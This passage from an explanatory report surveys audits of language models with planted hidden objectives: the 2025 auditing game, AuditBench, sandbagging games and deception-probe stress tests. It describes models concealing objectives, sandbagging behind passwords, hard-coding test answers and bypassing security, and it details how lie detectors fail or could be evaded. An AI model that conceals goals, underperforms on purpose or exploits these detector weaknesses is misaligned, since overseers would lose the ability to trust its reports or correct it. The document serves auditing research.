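In such problems, the scale of the predictions does not affect the decision. If one model predicts that two delivery routes take 3 and 6 hours and another predicts 5 and 10, the first route is faster in both. If one model predicts 4 and 3.9 hours and the other predicts 3.9 and 4, the predictions are almost the same, but the faster route differs. The first disagreement is much larger by ordinary measures of uncertainty. Wan and colleagues treat each list of predictions as a vector, rescale the vectors to the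 same length and compare only their directions, so the first disagreement counts as zero.

Their algorithm keeps a set of candidate models and repeats four steps:

1. **Score.** For each possible experiment, it measures how far the remaining models disagree in direction.
2. **Choose.** It picks an experiment at random, giving more weight to those with more disagreement.
3. **Eliminate.** It drops models whose decisions, judged on all the results so far, have cost clearly more than those of the best model.
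4. **Stop.** It ends when the remaining models no longer disagree in direction.

The paper proves that this algorithm can stop earlier than one that ignores the decision. The proof assumes that no prediction lies too close to the point where the best option changes, and that every model that leads to worse decisions is worse by at least some fixed amount. Under these assumptions, the algorithm removes all the worse models after a bounded number of experiments, with any probability below 1 that the user chooses.

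Wan and colleagues construct a case in which two models have equal prediction errors but lead to different decisions. An algorithm that judges models by prediction error may then keep the one that leads to the worse decision, however much data it collects. This shows that ignoring the decision can fail badly, but not how often it does. Without assuming a fixed gap, the paper's general bound only matches the usual rate for methods that ignore the decision. At that rate, the number of experiments grows roughly with the inverse square of the loss the user will tolerate, so halving the tolerated loss takes about four times as many experiments.

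The researchers then tried all four combinations of the two choices on more than 60,000 patient records. The task was to predict heart disease when a missed case counts as a larger loss than a false alarm. Judging models by the loss from their decisions reduced that loss substantially, and choosing experiments by direction brought a moderate further reduction. The advantage of the full method grew as missed cases were given more weight relative to false alarms.

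A smaller experiment assigned five text tasks, such as summarising and translating, to four language models with limited capacity. Human raters had scored the models' outputs on 50 short texts. The full method again made the best assignments. Methods that minimised prediction error predicted the scores well but did not find the best assignment. The experiment only allocated tasks to the models and did not examine their internals.

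In the six-circuit example, too, the choice of tests mattered less than stopping once the action was clear. A team that already has a mapping programme might therefore get much of the benefit by checking after each result whether the decision is settled.

### From small causal systems to language models

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have compared the two rules on a language model's circuits. The causal studies are the nearest substitute, and some of their findings should hold for any system. Information about irrelevant parts does not improve a decision, and the saving in experiments shrinks as the question widens or as more of the same components matter to both the decision and the full map.

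The size of the saving does not carry over to larger networks. Zhang and colleagues compared queries with full graphs in systems of ten variables, while GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges between its components. An auditor has more to skip in a larger network, which could make the saving much bigger, but it is also harder to know in advance which parts he can skip.

The simulated systems also suited the policies unusually well, because Zhang and colleagues mostly tested each policy on systems drawn from the same distribution as its training examples. The prior was therefore correct by construction. In one test they trained the policies on a prior with twice as many connections as the real graphs had on average, and the query policy still did best. They expect a large mismatch between the prior and the real systems to remain a problem. Auditors have no collection of fully understood language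 models from which to estimate a prior over circuits, so they cannot tell how large their own mismatch is.

The most serious difference is that a simulator can calculate exactly how setting variable 3 affects variable 5, but no comparable formula takes a language model's circuit and returns "hidden objective" or "no hidden objective". The rule that a decision never needs more tests than a map assumes that someone could work out the answer from the map. If nobody can, the mapper might finish and still not know whether to release the model. An auditor can avoid part of this difficulty by testing behaviour directly, and audits of models with planted behaviours provide more relevant evidence on how well that works.

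The number of experiments may also be a poor measure of the work saved. An intervention on a gene can take weeks of laboratory work, while patching an attention head takes one run of the model. If people then spend hours working out what each head does, halving the number of patches saves little time unless it also reduces the number of heads they have to interpret.

### The cost of the prior and the losses

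Before scoring any experiment, an auditor needs a prior and the likelihood of each result. A mapper who uses EIG needs these too, though one who uses ACDC does not. The decision-focused auditor must also specify the losses and work out how each result bears on the target property.

The base example requires four losses. Agreeing on them may take much longer than writing them down, although B is worth running over a wide range of losses. If the developer later changes the list of possible actions, the auditor has to recalculate the values, whereas a map could be reused for other decisions.

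The compute required depends on the method. Zhang and colleagues needed about 7 GPU-hours to train a policy for ten variables and about 40 for thirty. Once trained, the policy chooses an intervention in less than a second, but a different query requires a new policy. They estimate that the main part of the training compute grows with the square of the number of variables. At that rate, training a policy to choose ten interventions on a system with 144 variables, one for each attention head in GPT-2 small, would take about 1,500 GPU-hours. A large developer could easily afford this if it had a realistic simulator to train on.

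Calculating the cost of a decision can be slow even for a small problem. In the epidemic example, Go and colleagues took about 390 seconds to evaluate one observation day, so checking all 15 candidate days would take more than an hour and a half. They used the gradient of the cost to search for a good day, which reduced the number of evaluations to between three and five. These times exclude the initial training of the network that estimates the parameters.

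The largest part of the work in an audit is probably finding out how reliable the tests are. The base example takes B's 80% detection rate as given. Suppose instead that the auditor measures it on 20 models with known hidden objectives, and B flags 16 of them. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is then about 58% to 92%. At 92%, B is worth about 3.2 for the release decision. Below 59.5%, it is worth nothing, because even a negative result leaves the probability of a hidden objective above the release threshold. The interval includes rates below 59.5%, so 20 models are not quite enough to show that the test is worth running.

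If the auditor tested 56 models, the number that Sheshadri and colleagues released, and the detection rate stayed about the same, the interval would narrow to between 68% and 89%. B would then have some value throughout the range. This assumes that the models are independent examples of the kind of objective the auditor is looking for. He also needs clean models to measure the false-alarm rate.

The auditor in the noisy example needed about five repeats of B to reach odds of 1:1000. Adding 56 calibration runs brings the total to 61, still far below 697. But each calibration run needs a model with a deliberately planted objective, and training one may take more work than hundreds of patches. The auditor can reduce the work per audit by reusing the calibration for many models, as long as B detects hidden objectives in the new models about as often as it did in the planted ones.

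## What audits of models with planted behaviours show

Auditors can measure how reliable a test is only on models whose hidden behaviour somebody already knows. Since 2025, several groups have planted such behaviours and asked people or AI agents to find them. The results give some idea of how far an auditor can get without a map of the network, and how much it helps to look inside.

### The 2025 auditing game

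The objective that Anthropic planted for its 2025 auditing game concerned reward models. A reward model is a second AI that scores a chatbot's answers during training, in imitation of human judges. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving a high score to any recipe that contains chocolate. The training of Claude 3.5 Haiku then had three parts:

1. **Knowledge.** The researchers trained the model on artificial blog posts, papers and similar documents that presented the 52 errors as real.
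2. **Habit.** They trained it to exploit 47 of the errors.
3. **Concealment.** They trained it never to admit why it behaved this way.

The finished model also exploited the other five errors. This suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, and not only 47 separate habits.

Four teams investigated the model, and three of them also received a sample of its training data. After a period of open investigation, each team was told about one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. Only the three teams with training data succeeded.

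The teams chatted with the model and listed its oddities, asked it to rate its own character (it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy), and made it begin answers with words that invited a confession. They also examined SAE features. The key step was finding the small part of the training data that described the errors. After that, a team could read the full list in the documents or ask the model for everything it had learned about reward models.

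One researcher on the fastest team found the documents about reward-model errors in 90 minutes. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI assistant with "potentially concerning behaviors" and searched through the active features until they found one that was most active on those documents.

The researchers used the feature to find documents in the training data and did not need to trace a circuit. In a follow-up, they gave the same sentence to an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning, and it found the documents equally well without using the model.

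The SAE was more useful for a narrower question, such as why the model put chocolate in an omelette. Searching the training data for similar text only returns more recipes. The features active while the model wrote its recipe included some about reward-model errors. The researchers switched these features on and off and showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. This is good evidence about a mechanism, and it required testing only a few features.

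The game was harder than a release decision because a developer can withhold a model without knowing all 52 errors. But it was also easier, because the teams knew from the start that something was wrong with the model, whereas the developer in the base example thinks its model is 90% likely to be clean. Anthropic also warns against drawing strong conclusions from the relative performance of four teams.

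### A replication on an open model

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone can download. They tested two tricks from the original study. One makes the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the other makes it continue a description of the assistant's strange behaviour. In the original study, these revealed information about reward-model errors in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples. After the researchers trained the replica to conceal its objective, they almost never did.

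One SAE feature still tracked the behaviour. It was active where the model exploited an error, for instance by adding needless decimal places or recommending a film, and on the artificial documents that described the errors. The SAE was trained on the unmodified Llama model, so an auditor may not have to train a new one for every audit.

This is the strongest evidence in these studies for looking inside a model, because simple questioning had failed. However, the researchers knew which behaviours to compare the feature with. The feature also responds to chemistry and other technical text in the original Llama model, so an auditor who did not know which behaviours to look for might have overlooked it. The researchers did not run an auditing game with the replica and are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team.

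### AuditBench

Games with human teams are hard to repeat because the players remember the answer. In 2025, Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with autonomous AI agents and gave them the model from Anthropic's game. Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach to the 56 models of AuditBench, which cover 14 behaviours and four training methods. One model flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

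The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens, then submits ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counts as a success if any of the ten is right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

Black-box tools use only the model's inputs and outputs, while white-box tools read or change its activations. The researchers also built "scaffolded" versions of three black-box tools, in which a second AI writes 20 or 100 varied inputs and the agent receives all the results at once.

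| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only (default) | 35.5% |
| Chat plus one simple black-box tool | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat plus transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat plus steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |
| Chat plus scaffolded prefilling (forcing the start of an answer) | 51.6% |
| Chat plus scaffolded user sampling (making the model write as the user) | 53.2% |
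| Chat plus scaffolded text completion (continuing raw text) | 58.0% |

In March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues announced figures of about 37% for the default agent and more than 50% for the best scaffolded tools. The table uses the paper's figures, which the researchers recalculated after finding an error in their training data and retraining the affected models.

The default agent's score is high for a method that uses no interpretability. It reliably found flattery, attempts at emotional bonding and self-promotion, because the models display these in ordinary answers. Behaviours that need a trigger were much harder to find. None of the white-box tools helped with the model that flatters only Anthropic's researchers. Scaffolded user sampling did help, because the model wrote messages from people who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then made the same claim and identified the behaviour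 in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model.

### Easier and harder targets

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, training the model either on 40,000 documents describing the behaviour or on transcripts of conversations that showed it. They then used one of two methods to discourage confessions. The weaker method trains the model to imitate answers that reveal nothing. The stronger one also uses confessions as examples of what to avoid.

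| Behaviour planted with | Training against confession | Average effect of adding a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | Success rises from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Transcripts | Weaker | Almost no change, at about 34% |
| Documents | Stronger | Success falls by 3.5 points |
| Transcripts | Stronger | Success falls by 3.8 points |

White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest targets. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3% for the models in the top row and 22.2% for those in the bottom row. On the hardest models, nine of the twelve added tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

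Scaffolded text completion depended even more on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of document-trained models, but its overall score of 58.0% implies a rate of about 31% on the transcript-trained ones. This is probably because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to reproduce them when it continues raw text. A model that developed a hidden objective naturally might not have been trained on any such documents.

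The difference matters for the release decision. Suppose the developer in the base example treats these success rates as detection rates and assumes a 10% false-alarm rate. The tool is then worth about 2.5 if hidden objectives resemble those in the document-trained models, where its average rate is 84.6%, but worth nothing if they resemble those in the transcript-trained models. Nobody knows which training method produces models more like a future model with a real hidden objective.

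The false-alarm rate in that calculation has to be assumed, because every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour and the agent submits ten guesses whatever it finds. AuditBench measures how well an agent identifies a behaviour that is certainly present, but a developer first needs to know whether the model has one.

### Evidence that the agent fails to use

The researchers also tested the tools without the agent, by passing a tool's output straight to a classifier and checking whether it pointed to the right behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but did not help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and trace it to three problems.

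Agents underuse good tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered simple text completion, the agent never tried it. When the agent could set the opening words of the model's answer, it often chose ones the model would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding helps because the agent no longer has to think of many good inputs itself.

Noisy tools can also distract the agent. Steering adds a fixed pattern to the model's activations, here one meant to make it more honest. The steered models often produced false confessions of misbehaviour, and the agent wasted time following them up. When given Petri's transcripts, the agent questioned the model about a third as often as it did by default, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from the transcripts, such as self-preservation.

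Finally, the agent can see the evidence and still not think of the right explanation. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. The SAE showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, which were close to the answer, but agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

Honesty steering lowered the agent's success rate by 13 points, although an ideal auditor would ignore an unhelpful tool. An auditor who ranks experiments by theoretical value will therefore overrate those whose results are hard to interpret. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap between theoretical and practical value may narrow with more capable agents, and models much stronger than Haiku 4.5 are now available.

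### What an internal test adds to a behavioural one

One AuditBench model argues against AI regulation when a user brings up specific legislation. In the version with documents and weaker concealment, chat alone found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, and chat with the SAE found it in 8. Scaffolded text completion found it in 15 of 16 without needing access to the model's activations. An auditor who had already used text completion could therefore have gained at most one more success in 16 runs from the SAE.

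An interpretability experiment is therefore useful only for what it adds to easier behavioural tests. In the base example, suppose the auditor has already run test B, which detects 80% of hidden objectives and flags 10% of clean models, and is considering a white-box test that also flags 10% of clean models.

| White-box test | Value alone | Value after B |
|---|---|---|
| Detects 80% of hidden objectives, with errors independent of B's | 2.05 | 1.20 |
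| Gives the same result as B on every model | 2.05 | 0 |
| Detects only the 20% of hidden objectives that B misses | 0 | About 1.6 |

The test in the bottom row is the best one to run after B, even though it would look useless in a comparison of average success rates. Petri's results on AuditBench show a similar pattern with real models. The agent with Petri's transcripts did worse than chat alone overall, but on models that defer to mistaken users, it found the behaviour in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone. On models that withhold information to protect animals, it found the behaviour in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone. An auditor could run both and combine the findings.

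On AuditBench's hardest models, where a white-box test would be most useful, the average white-box tool found fewer behaviours than chat alone. A team developing a white-box test should therefore report which behaviours the test finds that behavioural tests miss.

### A toy audit with a known ceiling

Guo and colleagues measured how much of the available information an auditor uses. They trained one small transformer on toxic internet comments and another on non-toxic ones. The auditor saw an input text, a continuation written by one of the models, and descriptions of the one to five most important SAE features. The auditor then had to decide which kind of comments that model had been trained on, and the score was the share of correct answers.

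The researchers first calculated how well an ideal auditor who knows how often each kind of evidence appears with each model would do. Adding SAE feature explanations helped up to three features, and then the benefit levelled off. At that point, the features alone provided about 96% of the improvement possible with all the evidence. The SAE had 8,192 hidden units, so an ideal auditor would need only a tiny part of a network's description to answer this question.

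The actual auditors were simulated. Guo and colleagues asked a language model, Qwen3-14B, to judge each case with and without the features.

| Features shown | Gain in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

With three features, the simulated auditors had nearly all the information they needed but gained only 2 percentage points. They kept improving with the fourth and fifth features, although an ideal auditor would have learned almost nothing new from them. Perhaps several overlapping descriptions made the pattern easier to notice.

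Part of the shortfall may come from the set-up. The researchers asked Qwen3-14B whether the model was "toxic/harmful", which differs slightly from what they had trained the model to be. The auditor also judged each text separately, because the researchers randomly assigned one of the two models to each text. In a real audit, all the texts come from the same model, so a small gain on each could add up. Even so, the study gives a reason to test explanations on the people or agents who will use them before producing more detailed ones.

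### Audits that include sound models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability during tests. Its games, run by the UK AI Security Institute with FAR.AI and Anthropic, come closer to a release decision because some of the models were not sandbagging. In the final game, a red team prepared two models that performed poorly unless the prompt contained a password, and three that did not sandbag. The red team could also give any model odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

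The auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply linear probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's activations. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three sound ones. In a second phase, with another 80 hours and the ability to train the models, they classified two correctly.

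Behavioural tests failed partly because the red team had trained the sandbagging models to imitate a genuinely weaker model. The probes did better and indicated deception in one sandbagging model across many tasks. But they also responded to the harmless habits, and the auditors found it hard to tell which readings to trust. After the game, the researchers tried SAEs and other methods, already knowing the answers. Some showed promise, but no result strongly suggested that these methods would have let the auditors win.

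These results point to a problem with audits that include only models with planted behaviours. A team that suspects every model would do well in the 2025 game or on AuditBench, but couldn't help a developer decide which models to release.

The most useful finding was that training a model on a single correct answer from the test restored every sandbagging model to its full performance. This also raised the scores of some models that weren't sandbagging, so it is an unreliable way to detect sandbagging. But a developer who wants to know what a model can do may not need to detect it, because they can train the model this way and then measure its performance. Similarly, hiding the airline names from the travel assistant was a single action that suited several hypotheses.

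Taylor and colleagues cautiously recommend this remedy for the short term. Models that respond to a password may be easier to restore than models that sandbag to pursue their own goals. The tests also had clear correct answers, which many dangerous tasks lack. The games included only ten models and one team of auditors, too few to estimate detection rates.

### A probability for each possible objective

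The audits so far end in a list of guesses or a verdict. A decision-focused auditor would prefer a probability for each possible objective, to combine with the losses. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Auditor*, infer such probabilities from a model's behaviour using Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which works back from an agent's actions to the reward it seems to pursue.

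Many rewards can explain the same behaviour. If Northway's flights always have the shortest transfers, an assistant that prefers Northway and one that prefers short transfers will make the same recommendations. Methods that return a single best estimate hide this ambiguity. Bou and colleagues keep a distribution over possible rewards and show that it narrows over successive rounds of evidence. Their method also flags unfamiliar prompts on which the inferred objective is unreliable.

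The researchers applied their method for inferring rewards to a language model trained to reduce toxicity, and to a second case about helpfulness. As a check, they trained a model with the inferred reward, and toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward.

The method supplies the posterior that value-of-information formulas require, without identifying a circuit. An auditor using it for a release decision would still have to specify which rewards count as dangerous and how bad each mistake would be. The method also relies on the observed behaviour reflecting the model's objective. If a model acts on a hidden objective only in situations the auditor never tries, the observed behaviour will fit a harmless reward just as well.

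### White-box evidence in system cards

Developers now use some of these tools on models they intend to release. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes using SAE features, attribution graphs and activation oracles in its alignment assessment. Attribution graphs trace a model's computation on a single prompt (Ameisen et al.). An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words.

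That assessment contributed to Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for the same model, which makes three main claims. The first is about what to expect of the model, given earlier models and how Anthropic trains them. The second is about what the alignment assessment found, including that the model has no dangerous coherent misaligned goals. The third is that the model could not have undermined the assessment. Together they resemble a Bayesian argument, with a prior, some evidence and a case for trusting the evidence, and they do not include a claim that anyone understands the whole model.

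*White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that Anthropic instead used white-box tools to help people choose which training transcripts to read. An automated system flagged transcripts in which certain features were unusually active, which revealed episodes of manipulation and of bypassing security. In one case, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active as the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. Such a screen can be useful even when the feature labels are rough, because people can check the flagged transcripts themselves, but they may never see episodes that the features miss.

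### How far planted behaviours resemble natural ones

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that the narrow training used to plant a behaviour changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, whereas a behaviour that developed over the whole of training might be more diffuse. In the 2025 game, the training data included documents that explained the objective, and one of the researchers acknowledged that these may have been important for all the auditing techniques. If a model acquired an objective through reinforcement learning alone, auditors might have no such text to find.

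The bias could also be in the opposite direction. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the auditors could not catch the models by reading their reasoning. A model that had to work out its strategy in writing might be easier to detect, unless it also resisted the audit.

Planting a behaviour can have side effects. An error in AuditBench's training data made some models end their answers with an invented reply from the user, in about a fifth of the transcripts the researchers sampled. An auditor could have mistaken this for the hidden behaviour, or used it to recognise a modified model. The researchers found it only because they searched the transcripts for behaviour they had not planted.

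As of October 2026, no published audit of this kind appears to have included a team that tried to map the whole mechanism. The successful teams in the 2025 game show that auditors can find a hidden objective without a map. But nobody has measured whether a mapping team would have caught the behaviours that every tool on AuditBench missed, or whether it would have cleared the three sound models in the sandbagging game. There is also no mapping time to compare with the 90 minutes that the fastest researcher needed. AuditBench's models are public, so a research group could give one team the audit tools and another the time and compute to trace circuits, then compare their answers.

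## Dangers that a targeted audit can miss

An auditor calculates the value of a test from a list of possible dangers, the test's error rates and the loss from each mistake. If any of these inputs is wrong, the test can have a positive calculated value and still lead to a worse decision.

### A danger that is not on the list

In the base example, the model has a 10% chance of a hidden objective, and test B is worth 2.05 because a negative result lets the developer release the model. Suppose there is also a 3% chance of another danger, D, which leaves an 87% chance that the model is clean. D might be a tendency to give wrong doses for a few rare drugs. It involves no hidden objective, so B gives a positive result for 10% of models with D, the same rate as for clean models. Releasing a model with D causes a loss of 100, and withholding it causes a loss of 0.

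An auditor who has not thought of D believes that the model is 90% likely to be clean. After a negative result, he puts the probability of danger at 2.4% and recommends release. The true expected loss from following B has three parts:

| The model has | Probability | Mistake | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden objective | 0.10 | B misses it 20% of the time | 2.0 |
| Danger D | 0.03 | B misses it 90% of the time | 2.7 |
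| Neither | 0.87 | B flags it 10% of the time | 0.435 |

The total is 5.135. Withholding the model without any test would have an expected loss of 0.87 × 5 = 4.35. The auditor calculated that B would reduce the loss by 2.05, but it increased the loss by 0.785.

If he had listed D, he would have put the probability of danger after a negative result at (0.020 + 0.027) / 0.83 = 5.7%, which is above the 4.8% release threshold. He would have withheld the model after either result, so B would have been worth 0. Each percentage point of probability for D lowers B's true value by about 0.95, so following B does harm once D is more than about 2.2% likely.

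B's results cannot reveal the mistake. The auditor expects a positive result 17% of the time, and the true rate is also 17%, because models with D test positive exactly as often as clean ones. Repeating B only makes him more confident. If the model has D, five repeats with independent errors are all negative 59% of the time, and he then puts the probability of danger below 0.01%.

A set of hypotheses is misspecified when none of them matches the true process. *Gibbs optimal design of experiments* (2023) restates the well-known result that the posterior then settles on the hypothesis whose predictions are closest to the truth, as measured by KL divergence. For a model with D, that hypothesis is "clean", which predicts B's results perfectly. The posterior would also settle on "clean" for a danger that set off B 40% of the time, because "clean" is the closest hypothesis for any alarm rate below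 about 42%, given these error rates. But the auditor could notice this danger, because a 40% alarm rate matches neither the 10% nor the 80% that his hypotheses predict.

### Choosing experiments with the wrong hypotheses

Rainforth and colleagues explain that Bayesian experimental design can be even more sensitive to misspecification than other Bayesian analyses, because the same faulty statistical model both selects the data and interprets them. In bad cases, an adaptive procedure can get stuck repeating similar experiments. An experiment's calculated value also accounts only for uncertainty among the listed hypotheses, not for doubt about the list itself. The auditor has no hypothesis about drug doses, so a test of the audited model's dosing advice has a calculated value of 0 and he never runs it.

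Rainforth and colleagues also offer the reassurance that, in theory, data gathered with a wrong model do not mislead a later analysis that uses a correct one. If the auditor adds D to his list next month, he can reuse B's results and will correctly conclude that they cannot distinguish D from a clean model, but he will still not have run the experiment that can.

Some methods try to allow for a wrong model from the start. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* treats the choice of experiments as a game. The experimenter moves first, and then an opponent called "nature" distorts the distribution of results to make the experiments as uninformative as possible, within a fixed limit on total distortion. Nature can distort results more for the experiments that look most informative, so the experimenter has less reason to trust a test that looks good only under her own assumptions. *Robust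 Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) deals with outliers and wrong assumptions about noise.

These methods could help an auditor whose test is noisier than he thinks, but they would not protect him from D, because B's results have the same distribution with or without D. Choosing how wide a range of alternative distributions to allow is also hard. *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review of the field, treats that choice as an open question, along with how to relate the range to what the experimenter knows about the model's faults.

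*Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) comes closer to a search for missing hypotheses. It keeps expected information gain and adds two scores. One measures the information gained or lost relative to the true model when the design came from a flawed one. The other measures how well the data would distinguish between models, and so favours experiments that would expose a modelling failure. An auditor could reserve a few tests for this, but would need at least a rough alternative to compare with the current list of hypotheses.

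### Lie detectors on lies they were not built for

An audit can also fail when the danger is on its list but the test does not measure it. Suppose an auditor asks the model whether it has a hidden objective and applies a lie detector to the answer. Many lie detectors are probes like those in the sandbagging game, and researchers usually train them on a model that has been told to lie, because those examples are easy to produce. A model with a hidden objective might instead have learned to lie during training.

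In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested detectors on both kinds of lie. They trained 13 models to hide something. One model assumes the user is a woman and uses feminine word forms when it translates her sentences into French, but denies knowing her gender when asked. The researchers kept only answers in which the model's written reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief.

The table gives each detector's median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies it catches and the share of honest answers it passes. Guessing scores 0.5.

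| Detector | What it uses | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie | Activations as the model replies to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated Questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Test B also has a balanced accuracy of 0.85, the average of its 80% detection rate for hidden objectives and the 90% rate at which it correctly clears models without them. If its balanced accuracy fell to 0.52 and its false-alarm rate stayed at 10%, it would detect only 14% of hidden objectives. An auditor who still assumed an 80% detection rate would release the model after a negative result. Even without D, the auditor's true expected loss would be 9.05, about twice the 4.5 from withholding.

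The detectors failed for different reasons. Apollo and Unrelated Questions scored close to chance even when a prompt, rather than training, made the model hide the user's gender, so they seem to detect this style of lie poorly. Did-You-Lie scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that the training weakened it.

Part of Apollo's drop may come from the alarm threshold, which the researchers set so that 1% of ordinary answers would trigger an alarm. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, does not depend on a threshold and fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. An auditor with some known lies of the right kind might recover part of the accuracy by moving the threshold.

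The best result on trained lies came from a language model that read the other model's written reasoning and judged whether that model was lying. It scored 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues warn that their selection of lies favoured this judge, because they had kept only lies visible in the reasoning. The judge scored 0.53 on prompted lies by Llama 3.3 70B, which does not reason in writing before it answers.

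Even a detector's published error rate can be wrong. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced the Apollo probe in 2025 and reported that it caught at least 96% of lies with a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in how the released code set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the detection rate on a role-play dataset to 73.2%. In the base example, that drop would reduce the value of such a test from about 4.1 to 1.8.

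### What the probes respond to

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the signals that probes pick up instead of lying. Three language models answered factual questions both as ordinary assistants and in character, for instance as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says by default, even if it suited the character.

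Most probes distinguished the true answers from the false ones, but they could have done so by recognising the instruction to play a character. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same instruction. On Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC then fell from 0.862 to 0.438 for one version of the Apollo probe and from 0.901 to 0.328 for Did-You-Lie. A probe with an AUROC below 0.5 tends to rate the lies as more truthful than the true answers. For a probe trained on a much larger set of paired honest and dishonest replies, the AUROC barely changed, from 0.906 to 0.901.

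In another test, the correct answer broke the instructions and the wrong answer followed them. The model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets, but the correct answer appeared as "(13)" and the wrong one as "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance, with AUROCs from 0.03 to 0.39, and the exception ranked wrong answers above correct ones on some of the other tests. These probes apparently respond in part to whether the model is following instructions. That could be a serious weakness in an audit, because a model that learned to deny its objective may be doing what it was trained to do.

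Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found a similar problem in Google's Gemma 3 models. In 29–41% of the examples labelled as deceptive, the model was told to lie but answered correctly. The probes detected these examples as reliably as real lies. The probes may have been detecting an intention to deceive, or only the instruction to lie.

Kumar also tested probes on types of deception they had not been trained on. In the largest model, a probe trained on false answers to factual questions had an AUROC of 1.00 on that type, 0.46 on deception in role-play and 0.15 on answers that contradicted the model's estimated beliefs.

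An auditor could instead train a separate probe for each type of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of honest and dishonest instructions for types such as bluffing, evasion and concealment, then tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

| Probe | Mean AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Generic instructions to be honest or deceptive | 0.689 |
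| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best type-specific probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

On one dataset, where the model was under pressure to deny facts it had learned, the score rose from 0.374 to 0.697. But the researchers picked the best type-specific probe after seeing the results, so 0.797 is an upper limit. Natarajan and colleagues have some evidence from artificial data that an auditor who knows what type of deception to expect can get similar gains by choosing a probe in advance. Auditors will therefore probably not test for types of deception they haven't considered.

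### How far better training data helps

Some of these failures come from narrow training data, which researchers can fix. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe partly on examples in which the instructions required a false answer. Its AUROC was 0.976 when both answers followed the same role-play instruction, and 1.000 on the bracket test. They had designed the training data to separate truth from obedience, so the improvement on role-play is the stronger evidence. They expect other false signals to remain. On one of the Gemma models, Did-You-Lie scored almost perfectly on all their tests for known false signals but only 0.171 on role-play.

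Kumar found that changing the style, for example to talk like a pirate or a robot, could reduce a probe's performance on the largest model to chance. Probes trained on four styles averaged 0.979 and 0.983 on two of the models when tested on four other styles. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on one family of models also detected deception in two others, and that signals carried over to different prompt templates and languages.

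Researchers measured these gains on lies they elicited with prompts, but the best of Cooney and colleagues' probes scored 0.65 on lies that models were trained to tell. A model might also learn to evade a detector, which none of these error rates accounts for.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers cannot yet establish whether a detector is reliable, because they cannot confidently label enough examples as deceptive or honest. A model trained to deny a behaviour may not be lying, since it may have learned the denial as a reflex or may believe it. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Checking for the belief is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can test a detector only on lies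 that some method already reveals.

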